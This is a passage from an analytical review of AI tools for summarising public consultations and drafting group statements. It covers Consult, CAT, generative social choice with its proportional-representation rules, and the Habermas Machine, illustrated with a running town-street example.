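People who correct a tool's answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. Anchoring does not explain the whole gap between CAT's two scores, because the tests also used different questions. But only the blind test measures how well a tool agrees with people who worked independently.

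Officials also disagree with one another, so no tool can be expected to reach an F1 of 1. In an earlier evaluation of Consult that Makinson and colleagues cite, two reviewers assigned identical themes to 62 per cent of responses, with an F1 of 0.81. In the welfare consultation, the figures were 65 per cent and 0.71. For responses submitted through an online campaign, the reviewers' F1 was only about 0.48. The Department for Transport cites a study of other texts in which trained annotators agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time and crowdworkers 56 per cent.

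The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's themes were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because all the reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose two reviewers each change a random 20 per cent of the answers, never in the same way. Each would then agree with Consult on 80 per cent of responses but with the other reviewer on only 64 per cent, even if Consult's answers were mediocre.

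The two scores, 0.71 and 0.82, also come from different phases of the evaluation, and experts gave further feedback on the themes between the phases. On the campaign responses, Consult's F1 against reviewers rose from 0.42–0.46 in the first phase to 0.86 in the second, so test conditions can change a score by far more than the gap between 0.71 and 0.82.

### What the tools missed

In both Consult evaluations, reviewers added two to three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult's errors were mostly omissions. CAT wrongly included material more often than it missed it, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71 in its blind test. In live use, researchers complained that CAT sometimes "read too much between the lines", and it occasionally mistook criticism for support or the reverse.

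A theme missing from the list altogether is a more serious loss. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 responses as containing a reason that the list lacked, while Consult did so for 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so an official relying on Consult would have thought that these people had given no reason. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers later decided that Consult had found most of the missing themes but dropped them when it condensed a longer draft of the list.

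CAT's blind test measured this step directly. Human researchers had found 165 themes in the answers to 11 questions, and CAT found 124 of them, or 75 per cent. Half of CAT's themes matched none of the human ones. These could be inventions, points too minor for the researchers to list, or real themes they overlooked. The evaluation does not establish which.

Like average ratings, an average F1 can conceal the loss of a small group. Suppose each of the town's 100 replies contains one of four themes, and a tool labels all of them correctly except the five night workers' replies, which it leaves blank. It makes the right decision in 395 of 400 cases and gets an average F1 of 0.95, well above any of the human baselines. Cohen's kappa, which the Department for Transport also reports, corrects for agreement by chance:

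kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the delivery theme alone, observed and chance agreement are both 95 per cent, so kappa is 0. A council would see the problem only if it asked for a separate score for each theme.

Consistent errors can also distort the totals. On one Scottish question, more than half of the reviewers' removals concerned a single theme. Consult had counted that theme 318 times and the second most common theme 277 times. The review changed the counts to 250 and 329, which reversed their order. Most themes moved by no more than one place, and Makinson and colleagues call the effect on rankings negligible, but a minister who asked for the most common argument would have received a different answer.

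The evaluations also tested for differences between groups. In the welfare consultation, Consult's F1 was 0.82 both for people with a disability or health condition and for those without. CAT showed no consistent differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language on three questions. Respondents to those questions came from a paid online panel, and only seven had no formal qualifications, so the result is weak evidence about people who struggle to write. The CAT analysis also did not test whether some groups' arguments were more likely to be missing from the list of themes.

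None of this is a good test for rare arguments. The welfare evaluation left themes below 5 per cent out of its comparison of rankings, a cutoff that would exclude the night workers if one fewer had replied. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses in the main phase, and the Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the list included every common theme. That is reasonable, but those roughly 3,200 responses could contain many arguments that only a few people made.

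CAT searches for rare themes, called "golden insights", and found 90 per cent of those on the final lists that officials approved. But the officials started from CAT's list and read only a random sample of the responses. If five of 10,000 people make a point that the tool misses, an official who reads 200 responses has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If those five people could see and correct the list, they would notice the omission at once.

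## Proportional representation: choosing several statements for a large group

An official who edits a list of themes has to decide how many people must share an opinion before including it. Voting theory has an explicit rule for this, which treats statements as candidates and participants as voters, so that choosing a set of statements for a large group works like electing a committee.

A slate doesn't require participants to compromise. A shopkeeper and a clean-air campaigner will probably never agree on one text about the high street, but each can find their own position in a slate that contains both "Close the street, the air is bad" and "Keep it open, shops need the trade". They do compete for places, because a slate short enough to read cannot hold every position in the town.

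### When a group can claim a place

If n participants share k places, each place corresponds to n/k participants. Justified representation is the rule that a like-minded group of at least n/k people must not go wholly unrepresented. When participants rate statements, a slate breaks the rule if there are a group S, a statement α and a rating θ such that

- S has at least n/k members,
- every member of S rates α at θ or higher, and
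- every member of S rates every statement on the slate below θ.

The town has 100 residents, so the threshold depends only on the number of places:

| Places on the slate | Residents needed for a claim | Groups with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | The 60 supporters and the 25 opponents |
| 10 | 10 | Also the ten who want access for disabled drivers |
| 20 | 5 | Also the five night workers |

With four places, the 15 residents in the two smallest groups are too few to claim one, even together. With seven places, the threshold is 15, so they could claim one together if they all gave a high rating to a statement such as "Close the street, with exemptions for people who depend on it." People count as like-minded if there is some statement they would all rate highly. An organiser therefore doesn't have to decide who belongs together, unlike a researcher who measures coverage.

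This protection is weak, though, because a group loses its claim once one member is satisfied. Suppose the slate has 20 places and one of the night workers also gives the top rating to "Close the street, the air is bad." A slate that includes that statement can satisfy the rule without including a statement about deliveries, even if the other four give everything on the slate the lowest rating.

### Equal space for equal numbers

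Justified representation does not limit how many places a small group gets on the slate. Suppose the town's four statements are "Close the street, the air is bad", "Keep it open, shops need the trade", "Keep it open and build more parking" and "Keep it open, the traffic will only move next door." All 60 supporters agree with the first statement, so no unrepresented group reaches 25 and the slate satisfies justified representation. But the 25 opponents have three of the four statements, so a councillor reading the slate would think most of the town opposed the closure.

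To prevent this, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) define balanced justified representation in *Generative Social Choice*. A slate meets this rule if every participant can be matched to one statement so that each statement stands for n/k people, rounded up or down, and no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other text at θ or higher while all rating their matched statements below θ. In the town, "Close the street, the air is bad" can stand for only 25 supporters. If it were the only statement for the closure, the other 35 would be matched to statements against it, and a group that large would break the rule. A balanced slate of four therefore contains at least two statements for the closure.

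Fish and colleagues assume that a statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and that a participant wants one statement that fits well more than several that fit partly. In their example, two statements are chosen for two participants. Each participant has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two vague statements 2. A rule that adds up ratings selects the vague pair, which gives each person 4 points rather than 3, but only the specific pair satisfies the balanced rule. The specific pair is more useful for a council that wants to know how opinions differ.

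A stricter rule would let a group object whenever all its members preferred the same other statement to the ones assigned to them, without requiring a common rating θ. Fish and colleagues prove that sometimes no slate satisfies this rule, because preferences can form a cycle, so that every slate leaves some group with an objection.

### How generative social choice builds a slate

An ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas here any text that someone could write is a candidate. Generative social choice, the method of Fish and colleagues, therefore uses a language model for two tasks. The model predicts how a participant would rate a statement they have never seen, and it writes new statements for groups of participants. An algorithm then fills the slate one place at a time:

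1. Among the participants who have no statement yet, it looks for the text whose (n/k)-th highest rating is as high as possible. For the town and four places, this is the 25th highest rating.
2. It adds that text to the slate and matches it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. It sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

Suppose every resident gives the top rating only to statements of their own position. After three rounds, the slate has two statements for the closure and one against it, representing 50 supporters and all 25 opponents. The remaining 25 residents are ten supporters, the ten who want disabled access and the five night workers. The last statement has to make the lowest rating among these 25 as high as possible, so it might be "Close the street, but let disabled drivers and late deliveries through." The balanced rule does not guarantee the night workers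 a mention, however, and a third statement about clean air would also have satisfied it.

If the predictions are exact and the model always finds the best possible text, the slate satisfies the balanced rule against every possible text. Suppose n/k people would all rate some text α at θ or higher. At the start of the round in which the first of them gets a statement, the whole group is still waiting, so α is available and has at least n/k ratings of θ or more. The algorithm chooses a text that does at least as well, so this first person rates their own statement at θ or higher, and the group has no claim.

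### A trial with 100 participants and five statements

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to answer open questions, sum up their position and rate how well five example statements captured their viewpoint. The scale ran from 0 to 6, where 3 meant "well", 5 "excellently" and 6 "exceptionally".

GPT-4o predicted participants' ratings from this material. It was poor at picking out people who might agree on a text, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster. For each place on the slate, they generated several candidates and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

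The predictions missed the true rating by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for DeliberationJudge on its original questions. GPT-4o had far more information, since participants took a median of 26 minutes to write their answers and the prompt included their ratings of four other statements. The test may also have been easy, because the example statements took distinct positions on abortion. Two versions of the same position would probably be harder to tell apart.

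The finished slate had three statements for abortion rights, one against and one in between. A new sample of 100 US residents rated all five, and the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it seems. The researchers matched people to statements after collecting the ratings, so most people ended up with one they already liked. As with DeliberationBank, the raters had not written the opinions behind the texts they rated, so the trial is only indirect evidence that the slate represents the participants. A comparison slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78 out of 100, and the difference of six people could easily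 be chance. Much of the success may come from offering people five different statements on an issue whose main positions are well known.

Fish and colleagues also checked for violations of the balanced rule by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, while a violation would have required 20. Both slates pass, but the test covers only five alternative statements per slate, and the guarantee applies to every possible statement.

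### When the predictions are wrong

A group that barely meets the threshold needs the model to predict every member's rating correctly. With 20 places, the night workers have a claim to one only if the algorithm counts all five of them. If the model predicts each rating correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. One mistake can leave only four people who seem to want late deliveries, too few for a place. The same error rate would have little effect on the 60 supporters.

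Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, work out how far the guarantee weakens. They describe the model's errors with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- δ is the most by which a new text can fall short of the rating the algorithm asked for.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the new text is sure to reach.
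- μ measures how much of the permitted length the model really uses, since GPT-4o tends to write less than it may.

The guarantee then covers only groups that are at least 1/(γμ) times as large as the normal threshold. It also allows a loss of up to 2β + δ points between the rating that another text would get from the whole group and the ratings that members give their own statements. If β and δ are 1 and γ and μ are 0.85, the allowed loss is three points and the threshold rises by 38 per cent, so the group of five night workers would need seven members. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss than 2β + δ with such a model. β is the largest error, and even the average error in the abortion trial was 0.93 points.

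In further simulations with 60 artificial participants whose true preferences were known, the two main algorithms produced no violations in 100 cases when the simulated model answered perfectly. With errors of the size in the example above, the more thorough algorithm violated the balanced rule in 45 cases and the faster one in 65. With errors about twice as large, nearly every slate had a violation. The violations were on average much milder than the formula's worst case, but a council still could not rely on a slate to satisfy the rule exactly.

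A test on real texts included 41 people's comments from the Polis conversation in Bowling Green. The slate from Boehmer and colleagues' algorithm scored 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.1 for a slate from a single prompt. GPT-4o wrote both slates and predicted the ratings, and no participant rated either slate. The instructions for predicting the ratings differed from those that had guided the algorithm, and the two sets of instructions produced predictions that correlated only weakly. This makes the test more independent, but it also means at least one set of predictions is a poor guide to what the participants would have said.

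Fish and colleagues have two answers to the problem of errors. Their theorem does not depend on a particular model, so the slates should come closer to the guarantee as models improve. For important decisions, they recommend "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the finished slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group with a claim. Otherwise, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate from the statements already voted on.

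In the town, with 20 places, the check would expose the omission if one night worker wrote a sentence about it and four others voted for that sentence. But those four would have to see it first, and in a large consultation most people vote on only a small part of what others have written. The check also doesn't protect against participants who hide instructions to the model in their replies. Fish and colleagues say the method must withstand this kind of manipulation before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions.

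### Choosing from participants' own words

Organisers can avoid part of this risk by filling the slate with participants' own sentences. Such a slate cannot contain an opinion that nobody expressed, and a resident can trace each sentence to a person. The argument for having a model write new statements is that one person's sentence often includes details that others reject. Fish and colleagues compared a statement by GPT-4o with the members' own statements in random groups of four participants. GPT-4o's statement beat all four 61 per cent of the time, judged by the lowest predicted rating in the group.

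De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, compared written and selected slates at real events. In a deliberative poll, small groups of participants propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks the few there is time to ask. The researchers audited 12 such sessions. They scored each slate by dividing the size of the largest group with a claim by n/k. Lower scores are better, and a slate that scores above 1 fails justified representation.

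| Who or what chose the questions | Eight US sessions, 48–65 questions each | Four international sessions, 164–293 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 0.74–1.68 | 0.80–2.23 |
| Random draw, on average | 1.08–1.46 | 1.20–1.27 |
| GPT-4o writing new questions, on average | 0.55–1.02 | 0.79–1.05 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.28–0.58 | 0.40–0.56 |
| Optimal choice of participants' own questions | 0.30–0.53 | 0.24–0.29 |

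The moderators' questions failed in six of the 12 sessions. In three of those, the neglected group had just enough people to reach the threshold for failure. In the worst, it had about 60 of the 293 participants, when 27 would have reached the threshold. A typical slate by GPT-4o scored better than the moderator's in ten sessions, but GPT-4o's average score still failed in three.

An optimal choice of participants' own questions did better than the best of GPT-4o's 100 attempts in all four large sessions. Of the eight smaller sessions, three were ties, and each method did better in some of the others. De and colleagues note that using participants' own questions may help with trust and transparency. They also note that GPT-4o's questions read more coherently and are quicker to produce, since finding the optimal selection can take too long during a large live event.

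The comparison put the moderators at a disadvantage. The optimisation, and the choice of the best attempt, used the same score that then ranked the results, while moderators may also have wanted clear questions that the experts could answer. De and colleagues also had no ratings from participants. Instead, they assumed that people like a question more the closer its meaning is to the one they proposed themselves, and measured this closeness with language-model software. The optimal slates still passed when the researchers switched to other software of the same kind, but they acknowledge that only participants could confirm the assumption. The assumption is more plausible for questions than for opinions. Such software could easily rate "Close the street" and "Do not close the street" as similar because both are about the same thing.

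Organisers may want a slate to have other qualities, such as politeness or broad appeal. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how requiring justified representation affects these qualities. They used answers to ten questions about campus protests, collected in two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, a platform where people write comments and vote on each other's. For each question, they selected eight comments by one of three scores, with and without the requirement. A person who approved of none of the eight counted as unrepresented.

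| Score for ranking comments | Unrepresented without the condition | Unrepresented with it | Average loss in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Software that rates a comment's tone and reasoning | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

Ranking by approval across political groups, which is meant to find common ground, satisfied justified representation on only half of the questions. Revel and colleagues suggest that it looks for agreement between three fixed groups and can miss people who divide along other lines. The software for tone and reasoning satisfied justified representation on all ten questions without using the votes. This result may be partly an artefact. Remesh collects each person's votes on only a few comments and uses a model to infer the rest, and the researchers suspect that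 the model predicts more approval for longer comments.

The condition lowers scores only slightly because it is easy to satisfy. One or two popular comments were enough on every question, which left at least six of the eight places for the highest-scoring comments. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule seems minimal, since a whole group can count as represented when only one member is satisfied. But they argue that common algorithms for satisfying it do not produce perverse slates in practice, and the fall in the number of unrepresented people supports this.

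*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares more ways of selecting comments, using six questions from the same Remesh data. The methods include approximate versions of both representation rules and one that seeks variety. The paper also introduces a version of the balanced rule that avoids comments with nearly the same supporters as one already on the slate. Otherwise, proportionality could let the town's 60 supporters fill several places with the same point about clean air.

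No method was best on every measure. When the slate was very short, the representation rules left the fewest people without a comment they approved of, and the researchers' own version typically did best with two or three comments. On somewhat longer slates, the method that seeks variety sometimes did better than the basic and balanced rules, although it guarantees nothing to any group. Picking the comments with the most approvals did about as badly as a random draw, or worse. These rankings come mainly from the two questions on which people disagreed most, so they could change with other topics. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in votes from a British online citizens' assembly. No model had to fill in missing votes there, but each group had only five members.

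### Groups below the threshold

Better predictions would not help a group that is too small to be entitled to a statement. Hafid and colleagues point out that a slate can satisfy both representation rules and still omit a novel but unpopular opinion. They recommend also measuring how far the most neglected opinion is from the closest statement on the slate, which would at least alert an organiser to the gap.

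Boehmer and colleagues partly solve this by limiting the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each group then controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. With n participants and a budget of B words, a statement of c words needs the support of c × n/B people, rounded up. If the town's 100 residents have 200 words, a ten-word statement needs five supporters, so the night workers could claim "Close the street, but allow late deliveries for night workers." They would have no claim if the same 200 words went to four statements of 50 words each. A word budget also stops a small camp from filling half the slate with one long statement.

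In a large consultation, proportional representation can leave a small group without a statement of its own. If 30 of 30,000 people share a concern, their proportional share of a 1,000-word slate is one word. If all statements were the same length, the slate would need 1,000 of them for the group to be entitled to one.

Long slates are also harder to build. When there are too many participants for one prompt, Fish and colleagues have the model work from random samples of them. They prove that the balanced rule still holds with high probability if the model answers perfectly and people's preferences have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like left to right or religious to secular. The sample size in the proof does not depend on the number of participants, but it grows at least with the fourth power of the number of places on the slate. Going from 4 places to 20, so that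 a group of five per cent can claim one, multiplies the sample size by more than 600. This is an upper limit on what the method needs, and smaller samples may work in practice.

Under proportional representation, some groups are too small to get a place on the slate. This is reasonable when the slate is meant to show how opinion divides, but it is the wrong standard for American rulemaking, where a single comment can matter. An official there needs a full list of the arguments as well as a slate.

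## One statement for the whole group: what endorsement shows

A slate can include both "Close the street" and "Keep it open", but a group statement needs the whole town to agree on one text. Researchers therefore usually judge it by endorsement, asking participants how much they agree with it. The answers don't show whether participants found their own opinions in the text. The town's group statement is "We want cleaner air on the high street, and any change should protect access and trade". A night worker could agree with it even though it doesn't mention deliveries, and a shopkeeper could reject it even though it mentions trade.

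People can also endorse a text without believing it. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues borrow a definition from linguistics, in which common ground is the set of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe them. Participants may also accept an outcome they disagree with because they consider the process fair. If a shopkeeper gives the statement 5 out of 7, she might mean that it is right, that she can live with it, or that the council ran the consultation properly. Any of these could be enough for the council to act on, but only the first would reveal much about her opinion.

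### The 2022 forerunner

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's first system of this kind. People in the United Kingdom, in groups of four or five, each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, used each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. The software combined the predictions for each candidate into a single score and showed the group the candidate with the highest score.

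The score came from a family of formulas that economists use to measure the welfare of a group:

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the size of the group and α sets how much inequality counts against a candidate. At α = 0, the score is the average. As α grows, it approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the score is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all the values.

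Suppose five residents would rate "Close the street" 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and "Close it in the daytime and allow late deliveries" 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first statement has the higher average, 5.6 to 4.8, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 4.8 to 4.6, and the higher minimum, 4 to 1.

In the experiments, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that candidates with a high average already reflected both sides' views. Sixteen texts by one model may also have been too similar for the formulas to rank them differently.

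In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, participants preferred the system's statements to those of models that were only prompted. On questions that divided a group, every member agreed at least mildly with a statement 41 per cent of the time. In 65 per cent of cases, participants also preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another member, though members had not written their opinions to win agreement.

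Bakker and colleagues tested how much endorsement depends on having one's opinion included. Without telling the participants, they withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model, then asked all five people to rate the statement. Those whose opinions were withheld agreed with it less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The researchers reasonably conclude that the statements depend on what the particular group wrote.

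But leaving someone's text out altogether lowered their agreement by only half a point. In many cases another member had probably written something similar, so the statement could still suit the excluded person. A council with only the agreement ratings would find it hard to tell whose reply the software had left out.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented in the journal *Science*, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach agreement through communication. It adds a round of criticism and replaces the welfare formula with elections. The members of a group, usually five, never talk to one another. One question takes about 15 minutes:

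1. Each member states how far they agree with a position, such as "Voting should be compulsory", and writes a short opinion in private.
2. A generative model writes 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a simulated election picks one. The machine repeats this process until it has four winners.
4. The members rank the four statements themselves, and a second election picks the group's first statement.
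5. Each member writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and the first statement to write revised candidates, which go through the same two elections.
6. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one, and state their own positions again.

Rankings have an advantage over the ratings used in the 2022 system, because averaging ratings assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and rewards participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a text.

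Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. Sometimes no draft does. Suppose that in a group of nine, seven members prefer draft A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A, so that every draft loses to another. The method then looks at chains of victories and counts each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. Draft X wins if, for every other draft Y,

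strongest chain from X to Y ≥ strongest chain from Y to X.

The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, and C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 7 to 5, so it wins.

The method suits a language model that writes many similar drafts, because exact copies of a draft do not split its vote. But Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that it favours majorities, because a draft that three of five members rank first wins even if the other two rank it last.

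The simulated election strongly influences what participants can endorse. The machine writes four sets of 16 candidate statements in each round, but the members see only four of the 64. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers the members' preferences instead of collecting them directly. If the reward model mispredicts what a night worker wants, a draft that mentions late deliveries may be eliminated before she can vote for it.

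Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. Their reward model, trained on real participants' rankings, predicted new rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model that was only prompted.

### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one comparison, the machine and human mediators each wrote a statement for a group based on its members' opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. The machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

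The margin is small. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants. A professional mediator might well beat the machine. Tessler and colleagues see its main value in saving time, treating participants fairly and working at a larger scale.

Revision made a bigger difference. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. Tessler and colleagues report that approval rose even after they accounted for the extra time and effort participants had spent, which may itself make people like a text better. The chance to object may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the draft.

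All these percentages come from choices between two texts. A night worker who must choose between two statements that both omit deliveries will still pick one, and her choice counts like any other. Surveys after the deliberations measured something closer to representation. Participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. But someone can feel influential because she was asked for her critique, even if the final text omits her point.

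Groups were less divided after the deliberation than before. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way, whereas groups with a human mediator converged about as much as those with the machine. Mediation therefore seems to have brought people together, whether the mediator was a human or the machine. Opinions moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

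These changes of mind make endorsement harder to interpret. Suppose a shopkeeper opposes the closure, reads the first statement, comes to accept a trial closure and then endorses a revised text that recommends one. Advocates of deliberation hope for changes like this, but the revised text does not represent the opinion she wrote at the start. A council that used the text as a record of the original replies would count one opponent too few.

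The explainer's account of one group's discussion of compulsory voting shows how far a successful group statement can depart from the participants' opinions. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also recommended that the government raise turnout by other means, which none of the five participants had proposed. By the end, four of the five opposed fining people who do not vote.

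The fifth person still disagreed at the end and had stopped taking part during the second round, so the revision could not use a critique from the person most likely to object. The new idea may have been the best part of the statement as a proposal, but none of the five people had written it, so it would not have belonged in a summary of what they wrote.

### What the minority's weight measures

Tessler and colleagues also tried to measure how much influence minorities had on the statements. They counted participants as in the minority if their first answers put them on the opposite side of the question from most of their group. Minorities made up 29 per cent of participants on average. Their weight matched that share in the first statements (0.29) and exceeded it in the revised ones (0.36).

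The weight comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that Zhu and colleagues also used to find unusual opinions. The researchers found the direction that separates a sentence like "Voting should be compulsory" from its opposite, and used it as an axis from agreement to disagreement. In simplified form, the weight w is the value that best fits

position of the statement = (1 − w) × majority's average position + w × minority's average position.

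Suppose the majority's opinions lie at +1 on the axis and the minority's at −1. Giving the minority a weight of 0.29 puts the first statement at 0.42, and raising the weight to 0.36 puts the revised statement at 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. The shift probably comes from the critiques, because people who already agree with the first statement have less to criticise. The minority's extra weight exceeds its proportional share, which is unfair if weight should match group size but desirable if rare views deserve priority.

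The measure shows which side a text supports but not which reasons it contains. "Close the street" and "Close the street, but let disabled drivers through" both support the closure, so they lie close together on the axis. But the ten residents who asked for access care only about the difference. They might not count as a minority, since someone who answers "somewhat agree" to closing the street belongs to the majority whatever conditions she attaches.

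A vague text can also get a high weight. "The council should consider both air quality and trade" would lie near the middle of the axis and get a weight of about 0.5, even though it gives nobody's reasons. And an average can hide large differences between groups. If the minority had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and 0 in the other half, the average would still be 0.29. Chooi and colleagues note that the finding holds only on average and guarantees nothing to the minority in a particular group.

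The explainer on LessWrong calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc" but agrees that developers need some way to demonstrate neutrality. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often combines ideas in ways that a mixture of the original opinions cannot capture.

People who had not taken part in the deliberations judged whether statements included the minority's view, and saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators'. Readers can notice a missing reason, which the axis does not show, so this check is more direct. But the comparison doesn't show whether both kinds of statement included the minority's view well or both did so poorly. It does suggest that the participants' preference for the machine's statements had little to do with better treatment of minorities.

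### Does the search for agreement favour bland text?

A machine that looks for the statement with the broadest support could choose one that says very little. "We want a high street that works for everyone" would offend nobody, but it would not help the council decide anything. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* raises the possibility that the Habermas Machine finds a compromise in wording and leaves the underlying tensions unaddressed. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's design overemphasises agreement.

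In *Computing consensus*, an anthropological study, Connor (2026) warns of "illusions of consensus", generic statements that many people can accept but give only the appearance of agreement. Connor mainly studied Polis and its developers' experiments with language models, using interviews, lectures, papers and media coverage. This evidence supports an argument about how developers understand consensus, but does not measure how often the Habermas Machine's statements are empty.

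Participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues rated the machine's statements as more informative than those of human mediators. This is good evidence against blandness, at least for small groups and compared with untrained writers. The finding that successful statements incorporate dissenting voices is weaker evidence, because it is based on embeddings, and the embedding of a bland text can also lie between those of two opposing sides.

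They also reply that common ground can take other forms. The machine could write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* likewise notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement. But a new prompt would change only the candidate statements. Unless the developers also changed how the machine chooses among them, a draft that included the dispute over trade would still have to beat smoother drafts in the simulated election.

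Their last reply is that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject. This protects participants only if everyone treats the text as a proposal. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could present such a statement as a unanimous view, or use it to justify otherwise unwarranted actions.

A later system, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on the drawbacks of broad appeal. Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind systems, also co-wrote the paper on it. Habermolt is a public website where AI delegates write opinions for their users, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers compared this process with nine other ways of producing one statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations.

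Two judge models scored the results. For representativeness, the judge read a delegate's opinion and profile and decided whether a statement suited that delegate better than one from a plain prompt. The score is the share of these comparisons that the statement won, so the plain prompt scores 0.50. The actionability scale runs from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| Source of the statement | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
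|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Prompt that asks for specifics | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Delegates' statements, Schulze winner | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement that suits everyone has to stay close to what they already agree on, which pushes it towards generic language. Naming a deadline or a responsible official will lose some support. The Schulze winners scored highest on representativeness but around 2 on actionability, which on this scale means they gave a direction without specifics.

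The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. Asking for specifics halved representativeness in the GPT model's judgements but raised it to 0.87 in the Claude model's, almost as high as the Schulze winner's score. Low and colleagues write that the delegates do not recognise the specific statement as theirs, but only the GPT model's judgements support this. No user rated any of the statements, so it is unclear how much support a statement would actually lose by being concrete.

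Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes changing what the machine optimises. Endorsement would be only one of four parts of a statement's score:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how closely the statement matches each cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Erasure rises when the statement omits critiques that someone has flagged as important. Organisers and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before the deliberation begins.

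Suppose a bland draft for the high street scores 0.9 on endorsement, 0.5 on coverage, 0.2 on diversity and 0.8 on erasure, while a draft with the exemptions scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The bland draft wins if only endorsement counts. If we weight each score by 0.25 and subtract erasure, the draft with the exemptions wins by 0.53 to 0.20.

Zaghouani proposes the formula for testing but reports no trial of it. Three of the formula's four parts rely on software that compares the meaning of texts, and this software could confuse a position with its opposite.

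Organisers could learn much of what endorsement doesn't show by asking a second question. After "How much do you agree with this statement?", they could ask how well it represents the participant's own perspective, as Zhu and colleagues did for summaries. A night worker who answers 6 to the first question and 1 to the second agrees with a statement that leaves out her perspective. If many participants answered this way, the council would know that the statement's approval was high partly because of what it left out.

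### From five people to a thousand

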